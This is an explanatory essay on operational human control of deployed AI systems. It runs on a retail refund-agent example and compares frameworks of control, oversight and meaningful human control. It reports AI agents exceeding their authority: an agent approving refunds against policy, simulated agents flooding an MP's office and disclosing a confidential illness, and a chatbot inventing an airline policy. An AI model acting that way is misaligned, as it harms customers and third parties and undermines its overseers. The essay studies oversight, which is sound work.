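# Operational human control of AI systems during deployment

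## What is being controlled, by whom and when

Operational human control is the work people do to keep an AI system reliable, safe, ethical and lawful while it is in use. Much of the research behind the idea concerns weapons and air defence, but the same problem arises in customer service, where it is easier to see what control involves.

Suppose a retailer uses an AI system to handle refund requests. A customer writes in about a broken kettle, and the system looks up the order, checks the complaint against the refund policy and sends the money back. A clerk watches a screen that lists every refund and has a button that halts the system. What must the clerk be able to do to count as controlling the system?

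Having the button may not give her control of the refunds. If the screen shows only names and amounts, she cannot tell a proper refund from an improper one. If the money leaves before the entry reaches her screen, the button can only prevent the next mistake. Her manager may have told her never to press it during the sales. If she does press it, someone still has to deal with the customers in the queue.

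Systems of this kind are already common. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports on a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders, commissioned by the communications firm Sinch. Nearly two-thirds already had AI agents running, and 74% had shut down or rolled back an agent that dealt with customers. Sinch sells products in this market, so its figures call for some caution. A roll-back is also a management decision, which is very different from a clerk catching one bad refund. In an anecdote reported by Digital Today, Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM, described a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds by itself, which is the kind of failure the clerk is there to catch.

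### The definition and its origin

*Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, *AI and Ethics*, 2024) defines operational human control as "the decision-making process and set of actions of one or more human operators" that keeps one or more AI systems effective in deployment, the period when people use a system for real tasks. The paper uses "effective" to mean "performant, safe, ethical, and legally compliant", so a refund system that is fast and cheap but denies customers money they are legally owed would not count as effective.

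They wrote the article because they doubted that older ideas about controlling automation still fit. Those ideas were developed for machines with a fairly narrow range of tasks, while newer AI systems can take on many tasks and behave in ways their makers did not foresee. The three authors drew their examples from defence and security, partly because people in that field have debated human control for over a decade and have real deployments to learn from. They also reasoned that a solution acceptable in such a dangerous field should be at least as acceptable in healthcare or transport. This second reason is weaker than it looks, because a method may be safe enough for a hospital or a shop and still depend on training and staffing that only an army will pay for.

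Tsamados and colleagues use the word "operational" to limit the subject to deployment and to distinguish control by people from control of one machine by another. The retailer could add a second AI model that screens refunds before payment, and this might well prevent more errors than the clerk does. But the screening would not count as operational human control unless a person used its results to decide or act. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025), a later paper on the difference between oversight and control, discusses the term and the grid it comes from.

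### The grid behind the definition

That grid comes from *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* by Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum (2020), who examined how people could remain answerable for weapons that act with little direction. *The Design of Human Oversight in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen's earlier outline of a doctoral project, starts from the premise that the autonomy, interactivity and adaptability of AI in these weapons make control in the strict sense impossible. The grid therefore spreads responsibility for control beyond the operator. It covers three phases of time and three layers, and the layers run from the machine itself to the institutions around it.

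| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 1. Supervision in advance | 2. No mechanism found | 3. Review afterwards |
| Socio-technical | 4. Control in advance | 5. Ongoing control | 6. Accountability |
| Technical | 7. Input | 8. Feedback mechanism | 9. Output |

The technical layer covers the system's internal operation. The system must receive the right input, compare its output with its goals, and leave results that people can check and understand afterwards. The socio-technical layer covers the interaction between people and the system. Before deployment, operators set limits and learn what the system can and cannot do. During deployment, they must understand its behaviour well enough to supervise it, and afterwards they must be able to explain what happened. The governance layer contains the institutions that decide in advance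 who is accountable to whom, and that can later demand an explanation and impose a penalty if the explanation is unsatisfactory.

For the retailer, box 4 might include a £100 ceiling on automatic refunds and a training day for the clerk. Box 5 covers her shift, and box 6 covers the meeting where she explains why a bad batch went through. Box 3 might be an outside auditor who reads the minutes of that meeting.

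Box 2 is empty because Verdiesen and colleagues found no process for institutional oversight of the system while it runs. They thought this gap would weaken other parts of the grid. Without an independent record of the deployment, later reviewers have little to check the operators' account against. Tsamados and colleagues mention continuous auditing of AI as a promising way to fill the gap.

Operational human control is another name for box 5. Tsamados and colleagues include in it what the operators decide and do, how the system behaves, and how the two depend on and change each other. They also distinguish two kinds of reason for a person to step in. An organisation can set some beforehand, as when every refund above £100 needs the clerk's approval. Others arise because the system is in a situation it is not suited to, such as a product recall that fills the queue with claims the policy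 was not written for. The £100 threshold will not flag the recall if each claim is for £30, so the clerk has to notice it.

The box's definition changed somewhat along with its name. Verdiesen and colleagues define box 5 as the operator's capacity to interact meaningfully with the system and understand what it is doing. The 2024 definition refers to decisions and actions that secure a result. A well-trained clerk who ignores the system all afternoon has the capacity but exercises no control under the later definition.

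### Foundation models and AI agents

The systems that prompted the 2024 article use foundation models, which developers train on vast amounts of data and can then adapt to many tasks. The language models behind ChatGPT are a familiar example. Such models are non-deterministic, meaning the same input can produce different outputs. Two customers with the same broken kettle may get different answers, and after a month of sensible refunds, the clerk can be less sure of tomorrow's than if the system followed fixed rules.

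An AI agent uses a model to carry out a task with many steps. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists an agent's three components as a model, tools for looking things up or taking action, and instructions. An agent that handles refunds, for example, runs in a loop. The model reads the customer's message and calls a tool that fetches the order. After receiving the order, the model may call another tool to check the delivery date, and eventually one that pays the refund. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool, when an error occurs, or when the agent reaches a limit on the number of steps. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent in this sense.

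The tools matter most to the clerk, because a wrong answer becomes a wrong payment through the tool that pays the refund. OpenAI's *A business leader’s guide to working with agents* names guardrails, limits that people set on the agent, where the other guide names instructions. A model can fail to follow an instruction not to pay more than £100, but a guardrail that makes the payment tool reject larger sums works whatever the model produces.

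Foundation models also make the grid's columns harder to separate. People instruct these systems in ordinary language while the systems are running, and the companies that supply the models keep updating them. Tsamados and colleagues describe this as a faster rotation through the phases. The retailer's agent may behave differently on Friday than it did on Monday, even though nobody at the retailer has changed it. The clerk then has to do work that belongs under "before deployment", such as learning the system's limits, as a regular part of the job.

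### The people involved

Four parties have a stake in the refund system. The developer builds it, though the model and the product around it may have different developers. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, here the retailer. The operator, here the clerk, directs, monitors or intervenes in the system while it runs. The affected person is the customer, who cannot monitor the system or intervene in it.

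The retailer that deploys the system decides most of what the clerk can do before she starts work. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* lists some of the choices an organisation makes when it offers a chatbot: what account information the chatbot may use, whether it can take actions, and which questions it passes to a person. The retailer also decides how many refunds one clerk must watch and whether she may halt them without asking permission.

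The deployer may have to pay for these choices, as Air Canada did in a case that PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline had no such policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars. The ruling settles who is liable to the customer. Operational human control concerns the separate question of whether any employee was in a position to correct the chatbot.

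With a personal AI agent, the operator is often the user. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* describes a simulation by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, in which six agents tried to get a refund for a train ticket after the claims deadline had passed. The simulated passenger told them to try everything and said she would do nothing herself. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to the office of her member of parliament. Fable 5.1 learned of her mother's illness from a confidential email and disclosed it to five organisations. Together, the six agents sent her bank 152 messages but never opened a dispute, largely because they could not pass identity checks without her.

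Each model ran only once, so the results are weak evidence about how the models compare, but they show what can happen when a user sets a goal and then leaves. With no operator there to stop the disclosure or take the phone call that the bank wanted, the mother lost some of her privacy and the agents were less useful to the passenger. The people affected included the mother and the staff who opened the emails, who were not customers and had no dealings with any of the agents.

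### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of human control often sort systems by the operator's position in a "loop" of decision and action. Tsamados and colleagues take the usual categories from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on autonomous weapons. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and applies force only on a person's command. A weapon with a human on the loop is supervised by an operator who can override it, and one with a human out of the loop acts without human input.

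The refund agent could work in any of these ways. The clerk might approve each payment before it goes out, watch the payments and halt them when something looks wrong, or not be involved at all. One system can also combine these arrangements. In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, AWS advises customers to pause an agent only for high-risk operations, because it says that reviewing every action leads to rubber-stamping. Under that advice, the clerk would be in the loop for a refund on a £900 television, but at most on the loop for a refund on a kettle.

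"Human in the loop" has a second meaning, which causes confusion. Tsamados and colleagues warn that machine-learning researchers use the phrase for a process in which human feedback improves a prediction model. In that sense, an employee who marks last month's refunds as right or wrong, so that developers can train a better model, is in the loop even though she has no power over a payment going out today. A supplier who promises a human in the loop could mean either arrangement, but feedback for training gives the retailer no control during deployment.

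Even in the first sense, the categories describe a person's position but not what she can do from it. Tsamados and colleagues note that there is not yet a comprehensive framework for what each position involves in practice. According to a table in *Losing the Loop*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, a person remains the primary authority when an AI system only ranks the options, but the ranking begins to shape her view before she has deliberated. For example, a clerk who approves every refund from a screen that already shows "recommended: approve" is in the loop by any definition, but she may be adding very little.

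Tsamados and colleagues compare two answers to how a person's decisions and an AI system's behaviour should fit together. In supervisory control, a person sets the goals, monitors an automatic system and intervenes when needed. In human-machine teaming, people and systems share the task and reallocate roles as conditions change.

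## The definition of operational human control, part by part

Tsamados and colleagues define operational human control as the decisions and actions by which one or more operators ensure that AI systems are performant, safe, ethical and legally compliant during deployment. Several of these terms need to be defined more precisely before the definition can be used to judge a real arrangement. "Ensuring" is the hardest to define, because a system can behave well without any help from its operator.

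### Decisions and actions

Decisions the retailer reserves for the clerk in advance require different work from her than unforeseen situations do. With a refund above £100, she has to judge the case well but does not have to find it. In a product recall, she must first notice that the claims have changed, then work out whether the refund policy still fits them and choose what to do, possibly while hundreds of payments are going out.

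An organisation needs a way to choose which decisions to reserve for people. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, propose sorting them by risk. An AI system would decide low-risk routine matters alone and propose decisions on moderate-risk ones under human supervision. A person would always make the final decision in high-risk work, such as controlling a surgical robot. They class basic customer support as low-risk, which is doubtful, because bereavement-fare advice is basic customer support and Air Canada lost a tribunal case over it. A single wrong refund for a kettle is a small matter, but a faulty update can repeat the error 4,000 times in an afternoon. Grading decisions one at a time does not account for that repetition.

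Organisations can also try to turn unforeseen situations into foreseen ones. Tsamados and colleagues discuss a proposal by Siebert and others for a "moral operational design domain", which adapts an idea from the car industry. Designers specify the conditions in which a system ought to operate, and a person must intervene if the system leaves those conditions. The specification also sets out that person's moral responsibility. The retailer might specify no more than 20 claims a day for any one product. If a recall pushed claims above that limit, the system would alert the clerk even if every claim were for £30.

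This is difficult because, as Tsamados and colleagues point out, complex environments contain many unknowns and keep changing. After its first recall, the retailer can limit claims per product, but the next surprise may be a gang that uses forged receipts to claim for a different product every time. The retailer can also simplify the environment, for example by letting the agent handle only small appliances bought in the past month. This leaves fewer surprises for the clerk to catch but more claims for people to process by hand.

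The definition covers both decision-making and actions. A clerk who studies an odd batch of refunds and decides to leave it alone has therefore carried out part of the control process, even though no intervention appears in the log. The definition also allows for several operators. One clerk might watch the payments while a supervisor has the authority to stop them, and together they could have control that neither has alone, if the clerk can reach the supervisor in time.

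### Two readings of "ensuring"

The wording in Tsamados and colleagues fits both control as a result and control as a capacity. Their definition refers to decisions and actions "ensuring" that a system is effective, but shortly before it they write of the operator's "ability" to ensure this. Suppose no improper refund goes out on Monday. If control is a result, the clerk had it that day because the system behaved well, but if control is a capacity, she had it only if she could have made the system behave well had it begun to go wrong.

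Other writers more often treat control as a capacity. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* cites an older definition by Herman, who called control "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". In 2019 Boardman and Butcher described human control of military AI as "the ability to make timely, informed choices" that influence a system and bring about the best possible operational outcomes. Boardman and McNeish report this description and related NATO research in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*.

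A NATO team broke the ability down into six dimensions. The operator needs:

- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action;
- a means of changing the system's behaviour, either in real time or by setting bounds beforehand;
- enough time to decide and act;
- an understanding of the situation;
- an understanding of the system's state and of the reasons for its recommendations;
- the ability to predict how the system will behave in different circumstances.

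Each of these comes in degrees. An experienced clerk may understand refunds thoroughly and still have four seconds in which to stop one.

Philosophers of action have tried to say what such a capacity amounts to. Shepherd (2013), in *The contours of control*, separates exercising control from possessing it. An agent exercises control by bringing behaviour into line with an intention in a way that does not depend on a fluke. To possess control, the agent must be able to do this repeatedly and under varying conditions. Shepherd measures the degree of control as a success rate:

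degree of control = circumstances in which the agent succeeds ÷ circumstances in which the agent tries

The circumstances are hypothetical, and they must be numerous and varied enough to give an informative figure. We must also specify what counts as success. In Shepherd's example, Bill aims at the bullseye in 100 circumstances and hits it in 11. His throw lands within one inch of it in 46 and within five inches in 82. His degree of control is therefore 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on how close a throw must land to count as a success.

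The same calculation would work for the clerk. Suppose she handles 100 faulty batches of refunds, which vary in size and kind of fault, and that she is more tired for some than for others. If she stops every wrong payment in 30 batches and keeps wrong payments below ten in 75, her control is 0.30 by the strict standard and 0.75 by the looser one. This still leaves a gap, because Shepherd counts only circumstances in which the agent tries. A clerk who is asleep could get an excellent score for what she would do if she were awake and trying.

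### An idle operator, a lucky one and a late one

Suppose the refund agent makes no mistakes for a month and the clerk never intervenes. If only the outcome matters, she controlled the system perfectly, even if she wasn't watching it. A stricter version of the result reading would require her own actions to have produced the outcome, but then nobody controlled the system that month, because it needed no correction.

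In 1978, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed a similar case, in which a driver coasts downhill, satisfied with the car's speed and direction, and never touches the brake or the wheel. Frankfurt held that she is in control because she is ready to intervene if something goes wrong. The idle clerk would have control for the same reason.

*Agentially Controlled Action* argues that being ready to take over is not enough for control. The brainstem regulates most of our breathing without our attention, although we can take over at almost any moment. If being able to take over were enough, we would be controlling our breathing even when we weren't thinking about it. The paper concludes that the coasting driver has control because she attends to the car's speed and direction and keeps deciding that she does not need the brake. If she shuts her eyes or gets lost in thought, she loses control,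 even if the car follows the same path.

This fits the definition of operational human control well. A clerk who follows the refunds and keeps judging them acceptable is going through a decision-making process, unlike a clerk who has the same button but is absorbed in her phone. Like the breathing reflex, automatic payment limits can keep the refunds within bounds without anyone attending to them. The analogy is weaker on duration, because the driver has to concentrate for a few minutes and the clerk for a month.

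The lucky operator is an easier case. A faulty update is about to send out 4,000 duplicate refunds. The clerk hasn't noticed, but her screen is slow, so she halts the system to restart it, and someone finds the fault while it is down. The outcome is excellent, but it depended on luck. Shepherd's example of such luck is Frankie, a baseball player who has never hit a home run. He shuts his eyes, swings wildly and hits one. If the ball had come in an inch higher or slightly faster, he would probably have missed. Similarly, the duplicate refunds would have gone out if the clerk's screen had slowed down ten minutes later. Carter and Shepherd (2023), in *Intentional action and knowledge‑centered theories of control*, summarise a common view among philosophers of action as the idea that "control precludes accidentality". On that view, the clerk did not control the outcome, though the retailer's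 incident log might still record a successful human intervention.

Now suppose that the clerk is skilled and alert. She spots the duplicates within ten seconds and presses the button, but the command waits in a queue for another thirty, and by then the money has gone. If capacity includes only her own abilities and not her equipment, she had it. But Boardman and Butcher require choices to be timely, and Liu and Xu require them to shape the outcome. In Liu and Xu's example, when a physician disputes an AI system's diagnosis, the software must let the physician change it and must then use the changed version. By that standard, the clerk had no control over the duplicate refunds, although she may have had some over the next batch.

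The verdict would reverse if stop commands normally took effect within a second and a rare network fault had delayed this one. The clerk would then have possessed a high degree of control and failed on one occasion. Shepherd similarly argues that a poor basketball shot that drops in after an odd bounce shows no more control than a better shot that rolls around the rim and out.

The capacity reading handles these cases better, provided that the capacity includes the operator's tools and time and that she is paying attention. It also avoids an odd consequence of the strict result reading, under which a single improper kettle refund would show that nobody was in control. Results are still evidence of capacity. The retailer learns little about the clerk from one quiet month, but a good deal from a record of many different faults that she caught in time. The practical drawback is that the retailer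 can see good results in the logs but may not be able to see whether the clerk can deal with rare faults until it stages some.

### Performance control and socio-legal control

Tsamados and colleagues sort human interventions by the risk they address, drawing on Boardman and Butcher and on earlier work by Sharkey. In performance control, operators correct or replace a system that malfunctions or becomes unreliable in unexpected circumstances. For example, a clerk exercises performance control by cancelling the second payment when the agent pays the same customer twice.

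Socio-legal control applies when a situation calls for a moral or legal judgement. For example, a widow might ask, one day after the deadline, to return a kettle that her husband bought shortly before he died. The agent refuses, as the policy requires. Nothing has malfunctioned, but the clerk may see a reason to make an exception.

The case for leaving such judgements to people rests on two claims. The first is that operators can recognise when a decision needs moral or legal judgement that the system cannot provide. The second is that someone must be morally accountable for the decision, and the system cannot be. Better AI could weaken the first claim. But even if an agent made exceptions for bereaved customers as sensibly as the clerk does, the second claim would still be a reason to have a person make or approve them.

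Boardman and Butcher make nearly the same distinction under different names. In Boardman and McNeish's summary, *effective* human control serves system performance and military effectiveness, while *meaningful* human control serves compliance with ethical and legal obligations. "Meaningful human control" also has a more elaborate philosophical sense, concerning how a system responds to human reasons and who is responsible for what it does.

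The word "effective" can easily mislead because its definition varies. Tsamados and colleagues call a system effective only if it is ethical and lawful as well as performant and safe, whereas Boardman and Butcher use "effective control" for the half of control that excludes ethics and law. A supplier who promises a retailer "effective human control" could therefore mean only a fast way to fix errors, with nothing to help the clerk recognise an unlawful refusal.

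Safety falls partly under each half. Suppose the agent tells a customer to keep using a kettle with faulty wiring. This is a malfunction if the agent misread the recall notice. But if it followed a notice worded too cautiously to protect anyone, the clerk has to judge whether to go beyond the notice, which looks more like a moral decision.

Tsamados and colleagues find that existing approaches tend to favour one kind of control to the detriment of the other, and that suggested interventions lean towards performance. They think this is partly because socio-legal concerns are hard to define in practical terms. The clerk's screen can easily show refunds per hour, but it is much harder to design a display that would show her the agent had become unfair to people who write poor English.

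### When a legal check slows the system down

The four aims can also conflict. Tsamados and colleagues note that an operator may have to stop a system altogether to review a legal or moral problem, deliberately setting performance aside.

Suppose that during a recall the agent handles 400 claims an hour. It pays 360 and refuses the other 40 because the customers have lost their receipts. The clerk suspects that the retailer cannot legally refuse recall claims for that reason, and the legal department needs two hours to find out. If she halts the agent, 800 customers wait, 720 of whom would have received the correct payment promptly. If she lets it run, 80 customers receive a refusal that may be unlawful, and some of them will never claim again.

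She would do better to hold the refusals and let the payments through, so that only 80 customers wait and nobody receives an unlawful refusal. But she can do this only if the retailer has given her a control that separates the two. If the designer of her screen gave her only one stop button, she has to choose between speed and legality.

The lawyers may conclude that the refusals were lawful, in which case a full halt would have delayed 800 people for nothing. The clerk may still have controlled the system well, since she had to act before she knew the answer. But her manager can complain about the 800 delays, and she has no matching figure for the unlawful refusals that her caution might have prevented.

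The definition joins the four aims with "and", so a system must apparently satisfy all of them at once. It makes more sense to judge this over the whole deployment than minute by minute, because otherwise control would lapse whenever an operator halted a system to keep it lawful. Over a whole deployment, a two-hour stop may be reasonable if it keeps decisions lawful. This is harder in air defence, where even a few seconds of review may take longer than the time available to stop a missile.

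Tsamados and colleagues say that one kind of control may take priority in a particular context, or when the risk it addresses is more likely or more serious. They do not give a rule for ranking the aims or say who should rank them. In practice, the deployer does much of the ranking by deciding when operators may halt the system and how to treat those who do. For example, a manager who forbids halts during the sales is putting speed ahead of any problem the clerk might notice.

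The deployer's discretion has limits, however. A retailer cannot put speed above the law, but it can decide how long customers should wait while someone resolves a legal doubt. Ethical aims that go beyond legal duties have less outside protection and are probably the easiest to put last. Settling such matters in advance would help, for instance by telling the clerk that she may hold any refusal for four hours without asking permission.

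If she has no such authority, her presence may mainly protect the company. Boardman and McNeish discuss "nominal human control", in which an organisation includes people largely to satisfy a policy or so that they can take the blame as a "moral crumple zone". These people have little or no power over the system, and Boardman and McNeish conclude that they could not be responsible or accountable for what it does.

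### How much risk control allows

Tsamados and colleagues hold that identifying acceptable risk comes before any approach to control. One consequence they draw is that some tasks allow so little risk that an unpredictable AI system would bring no net benefit, even with an operator in charge.

Suppose, for example, that a hospital will accept one wrong drug dose in a million, and an AI system gets one dose in a thousand wrong. Even an operator who catches 99% of the errors only brings the rate down to one in 100,000, which is still ten times too high. If the system is non-deterministic, the hospital may not know its error rate, or whether last month's rate still holds after an update. The right decision may then be not to use the system for this task.

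Tsamados and colleagues' second claim is that people may consider an unreliable system controlled if its errors are acceptable in the context, or even useful. They mention creative tasks, where an operator may value a model's hallucinations (the things it makes up) more than predictability. For example, a copywriter at the retailer might ask a model for thirty slogans for a new kettle and throw away 28, including one with the false claim that the kettle boils in four seconds. The model is unreliable by most standards, but she reads every slogan before any reach the public.

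An obvious objection is that this makes control depend on how much risk the deployer is willing to take. Suppose two retailers use the same agent, employ equally good clerks and make the same number of wrong refunds, but only the first retailer's board worries about the errors. It would be strange if, for that reason alone, the second retailer had control of its agent and the first did not. The definition would also let a company gain control of a bad system by lowering its standards.

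The best reply uses Shepherd's darts example. Bill scores 0.11 if he has to hit the bullseye and 0.82 if he only has to come within five inches, but his aim is the same in both cases. Similarly, a deployer can choose how many errors to accept, but the operator's success rate at that level is a matter of fact. Anyone who calls a system controlled should therefore state how many errors they accept. The relaxed retailer would have to say that its clerk keeps wrong payments below ten in three-quarters of faulty batches, so readers could see that its claim is modest.

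The definition also limits what the deployer can choose. Legal compliance remains one of the four aims whatever the board thinks of the risk, and Tsamados and colleagues call for standards to assess the type and level of risk that particular technologies pose. But they leave the assessment of risk appetite to "decision-makers", who are often not the people harmed by the errors. The copywriter wastes her own time on bad slogans, whereas a customer who loses a refund never agreed to the retailer's error rate. The second claim is therefore convincing where the person who accepts the errors also bears them, or can discard them before they reach anyone else. If the retailer let the same model publish its slogans directly, the four-second kettle would become a false claim to the public, which its creative value would not excuse.

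### Where deployment begins

If deployment is the period when people use a system for real tasks, it can begin before a public release. For example, a software company's engineers might use an unfinished agent to change the company's live billing code. If the agent makes a mistake, customers who have never heard of it could be charged the wrong amount. Internal use of this kind should count as deployment, and the engineers who direct the agent are its operators.

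Tests are harder to classify. Tsamados and colleagues recommend testing people and systems together in realistic settings, in detailed simulations or through "deployment in contained environments". So they call some tests deployment, but they do not say how well contained the environment must be or what happens when containment fails.

Suppose the retailer tries out a new refund agent on copies of old orders. A wrong refund only changes a number in a file if the payment tool is a dummy, but it moves real money if somebody has left the tool connected to the bank. Live internet access creates the same problem less obviously, because the agent might write to a real customer or alter a real website while working on an invented task. The retailer intends all of this as testing, but some of it is deployment if judged by its effects.

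A test's effects are a better guide than its label to whether it needs operational control, since safety and legality largely concern what happens to people and property. A tester whose agent can reach the outside world needs the means to stop it from doing harm there. The aim of good performance applies less easily to tests, because testers run them partly to see the system fail and will learn very little if they correct every mistake. A tester should therefore block a real payment but let the agent go on misreading an invented order.

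Preparation is also hard to separate from use. Boardman and McNeish write that real-time supervision may be impossible when an enemy cuts communications, a defensive weapon has to react too fast, or there are more systems than people can watch. Control may then have to come from decisions people make beforehand about where, when and how long a system may act, and under what conditions it must abort. On a strict reading of "during deployment", these decisions fall outside operational human control, even though they may be the only human decisions that affect the outcome.

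Boardman and McNeish suggest a way to make the boundary less strict. They describe development, testing, deployment and revision as a continuous cycle, and they note that the grid of three phases can apply to a system's whole life or to one particular operation. The refund agent may have been in deployment for a year when the clerk lowers its payment ceiling one morning. She is setting limits in advance for that day's refunds, but she is also controlling a system that has been in use all year. Anyone applying the definition therefore has to say which period they mean, especially for a system that acts too fast for people to correct once it has started.

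## How it differs from oversight and meaningful human control

People other than the clerk also affect the refunds. A director decided last year to use an agent, a developer may retrain its model next month, and an auditor may read the logs in the spring. Operational human control covers these people only if they act while the agent is in use. Two related ideas, human oversight and meaningful human control, include many of them. The three overlap, but a retailer can have any one without the others.

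### Oversight as a layer around the task

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of an AI system as "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" when people use the system for a specific task. One or more people must monitor what the system does and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

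Gaube and colleagues call oversight "deliberate" because an organisation has to set it up by giving particular people the role, training them and finding them a place in its structure. The organisation can also divide the work among several people, but responsibility may then become diffuse. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers.

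The framework separates a task from its oversight. In its medical example, an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans. The doctors who use the tool's warnings to reach a diagnosis belong to the task layer, while a senior radiologist who audits those diagnoses belongs to the oversight layer. These are roles, so one person can hold both. A radiologist who notices and overrides a wrong result while using the tool is doing the task and overseeing the tool at the same time.

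Gaube and colleagues then divide oversight itself into at least three layers:

- In real-time oversight, people halt, change or override single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient.
- In systemic oversight, people look at many cases together and change the system, the task or the organisation. A designer might notice that a model is becoming less accurate and retrain it.
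- In compliance oversight, people enforce regulations and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to insist on retraining.

Of these, only real-time oversight clearly falls within operational human control. Compliance oversight is a less clear case because Gaube and colleagues describe it as real-time monitoring, but an officer who works from patient reports presumably acts some time after the event.

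A retailer could have oversight without operational human control. Suppose it employs no clerk and the agent runs unattended, but every Monday an analyst reviews a sample of the previous week's refusals, pays the customers who were wrongly refused, and asks the developer to correct the fault. This is oversight because the retailer has given her the job of monitoring and intervening, and fewer customers suffer as a result. But she can't do anything about a wrong refusal on the day it goes out. She acts during deployment if deployment means the whole year, but nobody controls the agent while it handles an individual refund.

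A person can also exercise operational human control without being an overseer. The simulated train passenger in the first section left her agents alone for 15 days. If she had read each email before it went out and stopped the one about her mother's illness, she would have exercised operational human control, even though no organisation had made her an overseer or trained her. If we said that she had appointed herself, "deliberate" would mean little more than "on purpose".

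Operational control and oversight also have different aims. Gaube and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main goal of oversight and allow efficiency as a secondary one. A copywriter who rejects thirty of a model's slogans because they are dull is using operational control to improve the model's performance, even though dull slogans pose little risk.

### Control before the failure, oversight after it

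Gaube and colleagues would say that a clerk who stops a bad payment is overseeing the agent. David Manheim and Aidan Homewood, in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, would mostly call this control. In their proposal, control is operational and acts before or during use to prevent failures. Oversight either acts afterwards or belongs to policy and governance. It detects failures, repairs the damage or gives people an incentive to prevent the next one.

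The distinction between control and oversight draws partly on research into company boards. Cullen and Brennan found in 2017 that writers in that field used "control", "monitoring" and "oversight" inconsistently. A board that oversees a company watches what others do without running the company itself, whereas control requires the power to act directly.

Control in this sense is broader than operational human control, because it includes technical limits that people set in advance. A payment tool that rejects refunds above £100 is a form of control even when nobody is watching. Oversight is broad too, covering a customer's right to appeal to a person, liability for harm, and the reporting of accidents and near misses.

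Oversight and control can overlap. Manheim and Homewood count red-teaming, in which people try to make a system fail, as oversight even though it happens before the system's release. They also describe "active oversight", in which a person monitors a system in real time and can intervene. They explain that oversight can prevent a failure only by using a control. If an alarm flags an odd refund and a clerk blocks it, the alarm provides oversight and the block is a control. This helps separate noticing a problem from being able to stop it, but a clerk who does both within five seconds could be described as exercising either oversight or control.

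### The factory inspector

Manheim and Homewood use the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end to show how much the label can depend on where people draw the boundary of the system.

A factory inspector who rejects faulty kettles may be providing oversight or control, depending on what counts as the system. If the system is only the machinery, it has finished its work when a kettle reaches her. A faulty kettle is then a failure that has already happened, and catching it is oversight. If the system includes the inspector, it fails only when a faulty kettle leaves the factory. Her work is then control, because she is a human in the loop who prevents failures.

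Management chooses the boundary, and Manheim and Homewood insist that this choice can have practical effects. For example, a manager who treats the inspector as separate will probably track how many faulty kettles the machinery produces. A manager who counts only the faulty kettles that reach the shops may let the machinery deteriorate as long as the inspector keeps catching them.

The same question comes up inside AI systems. A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it answers, and may reject an unacceptable idea along the way. If the system is the underlying language model, this filtering seems to come after the failure. Manheim and Homewood prefer to treat the whole reasoning model as the system, which makes the filtering a control during use. It is not operational *human* control on either view, because no person takes part.

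Moving the boundary does not give the inspector more time or better eyesight. An assessment of operational human control should first establish what she can see and do, and then what she is controlling. If she can reject kettles but cannot stop the machinery, she has some control over which kettles leave the factory but none over how many faulty ones it makes.

### The criticism of the 2024 account

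Manheim and Homewood criticize the paper by Tsamados and colleagues for concentrating on the timing of control and neglecting the grid's layers, which they consider central to distinguishing oversight from control. They also object that the paper, which is devoted to control, has no implications for oversight, even though people often cannot supervise a system in real time.

The second complaint is more serious. A car's fuel injection works too fast for anyone to supervise. Speed is also an obstacle when a language model changes the code of a complex system, but Manheim and Homewood argue that watching the changes arrive achieves little in any case, because even the developers who work on the code often do not understand what the changes do. People can still run tests on them.

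Tsamados and colleagues could answer the point about layers fairly easily, because they explicitly chose one box of the grid, ongoing control in the socio-technical layer. They also had a reason to keep the subject narrow. They complain that the literature on meaningful human control covers all three phases, and that this makes it harder to derive practical guidance for operators and the organisations that employ them.

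They could also reply that they agree about the limits of supervision. They argue that AI systems built on foundation models process data too fast and at too large a scale for operators to monitor, interpret and correct in time. But they conclude that people and systems should work together differently during use, whereas Manheim and Homewood also look to other safeguards.

This reply only partly succeeds, because closer cooperation will not help if the harm is done before a person can take part, or if nobody can tell a good code change from a bad one. Gaube and colleagues concede a similar limit to their own framework. They say that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting agents, and that such systems may also need guardrails from the start. The University of York reaches much the same conclusion about operational control. Where people lack the time, knowledge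 or skill to override a system, someone has to establish enough confidence in it before it operates.

If the refund agent made fifty payments a second, the retailer would need to test it thoroughly, cap its spending and have a way to recover money afterwards. The retailer could use the definition of operational human control to recognise that the clerk is not an adequate safeguard, but not to decide what should replace her. That limit is reasonable as long as nobody treats the definition as a complete plan for keeping the agent safe.

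### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners accepted it before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes the purpose of such control as avoiding responsibility gaps, situations in which no moral agent is responsible for what a system does. Boardman and Butcher use "meaningful" control differently, to mean the ethical and legal half of an operator's work.

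*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), an influential philosophical account, begins with why a person in the loop may not be enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has too little information and too few options. Another person may have real influence but be unable to respond well under pressure, or may misjudge what the machine can do.

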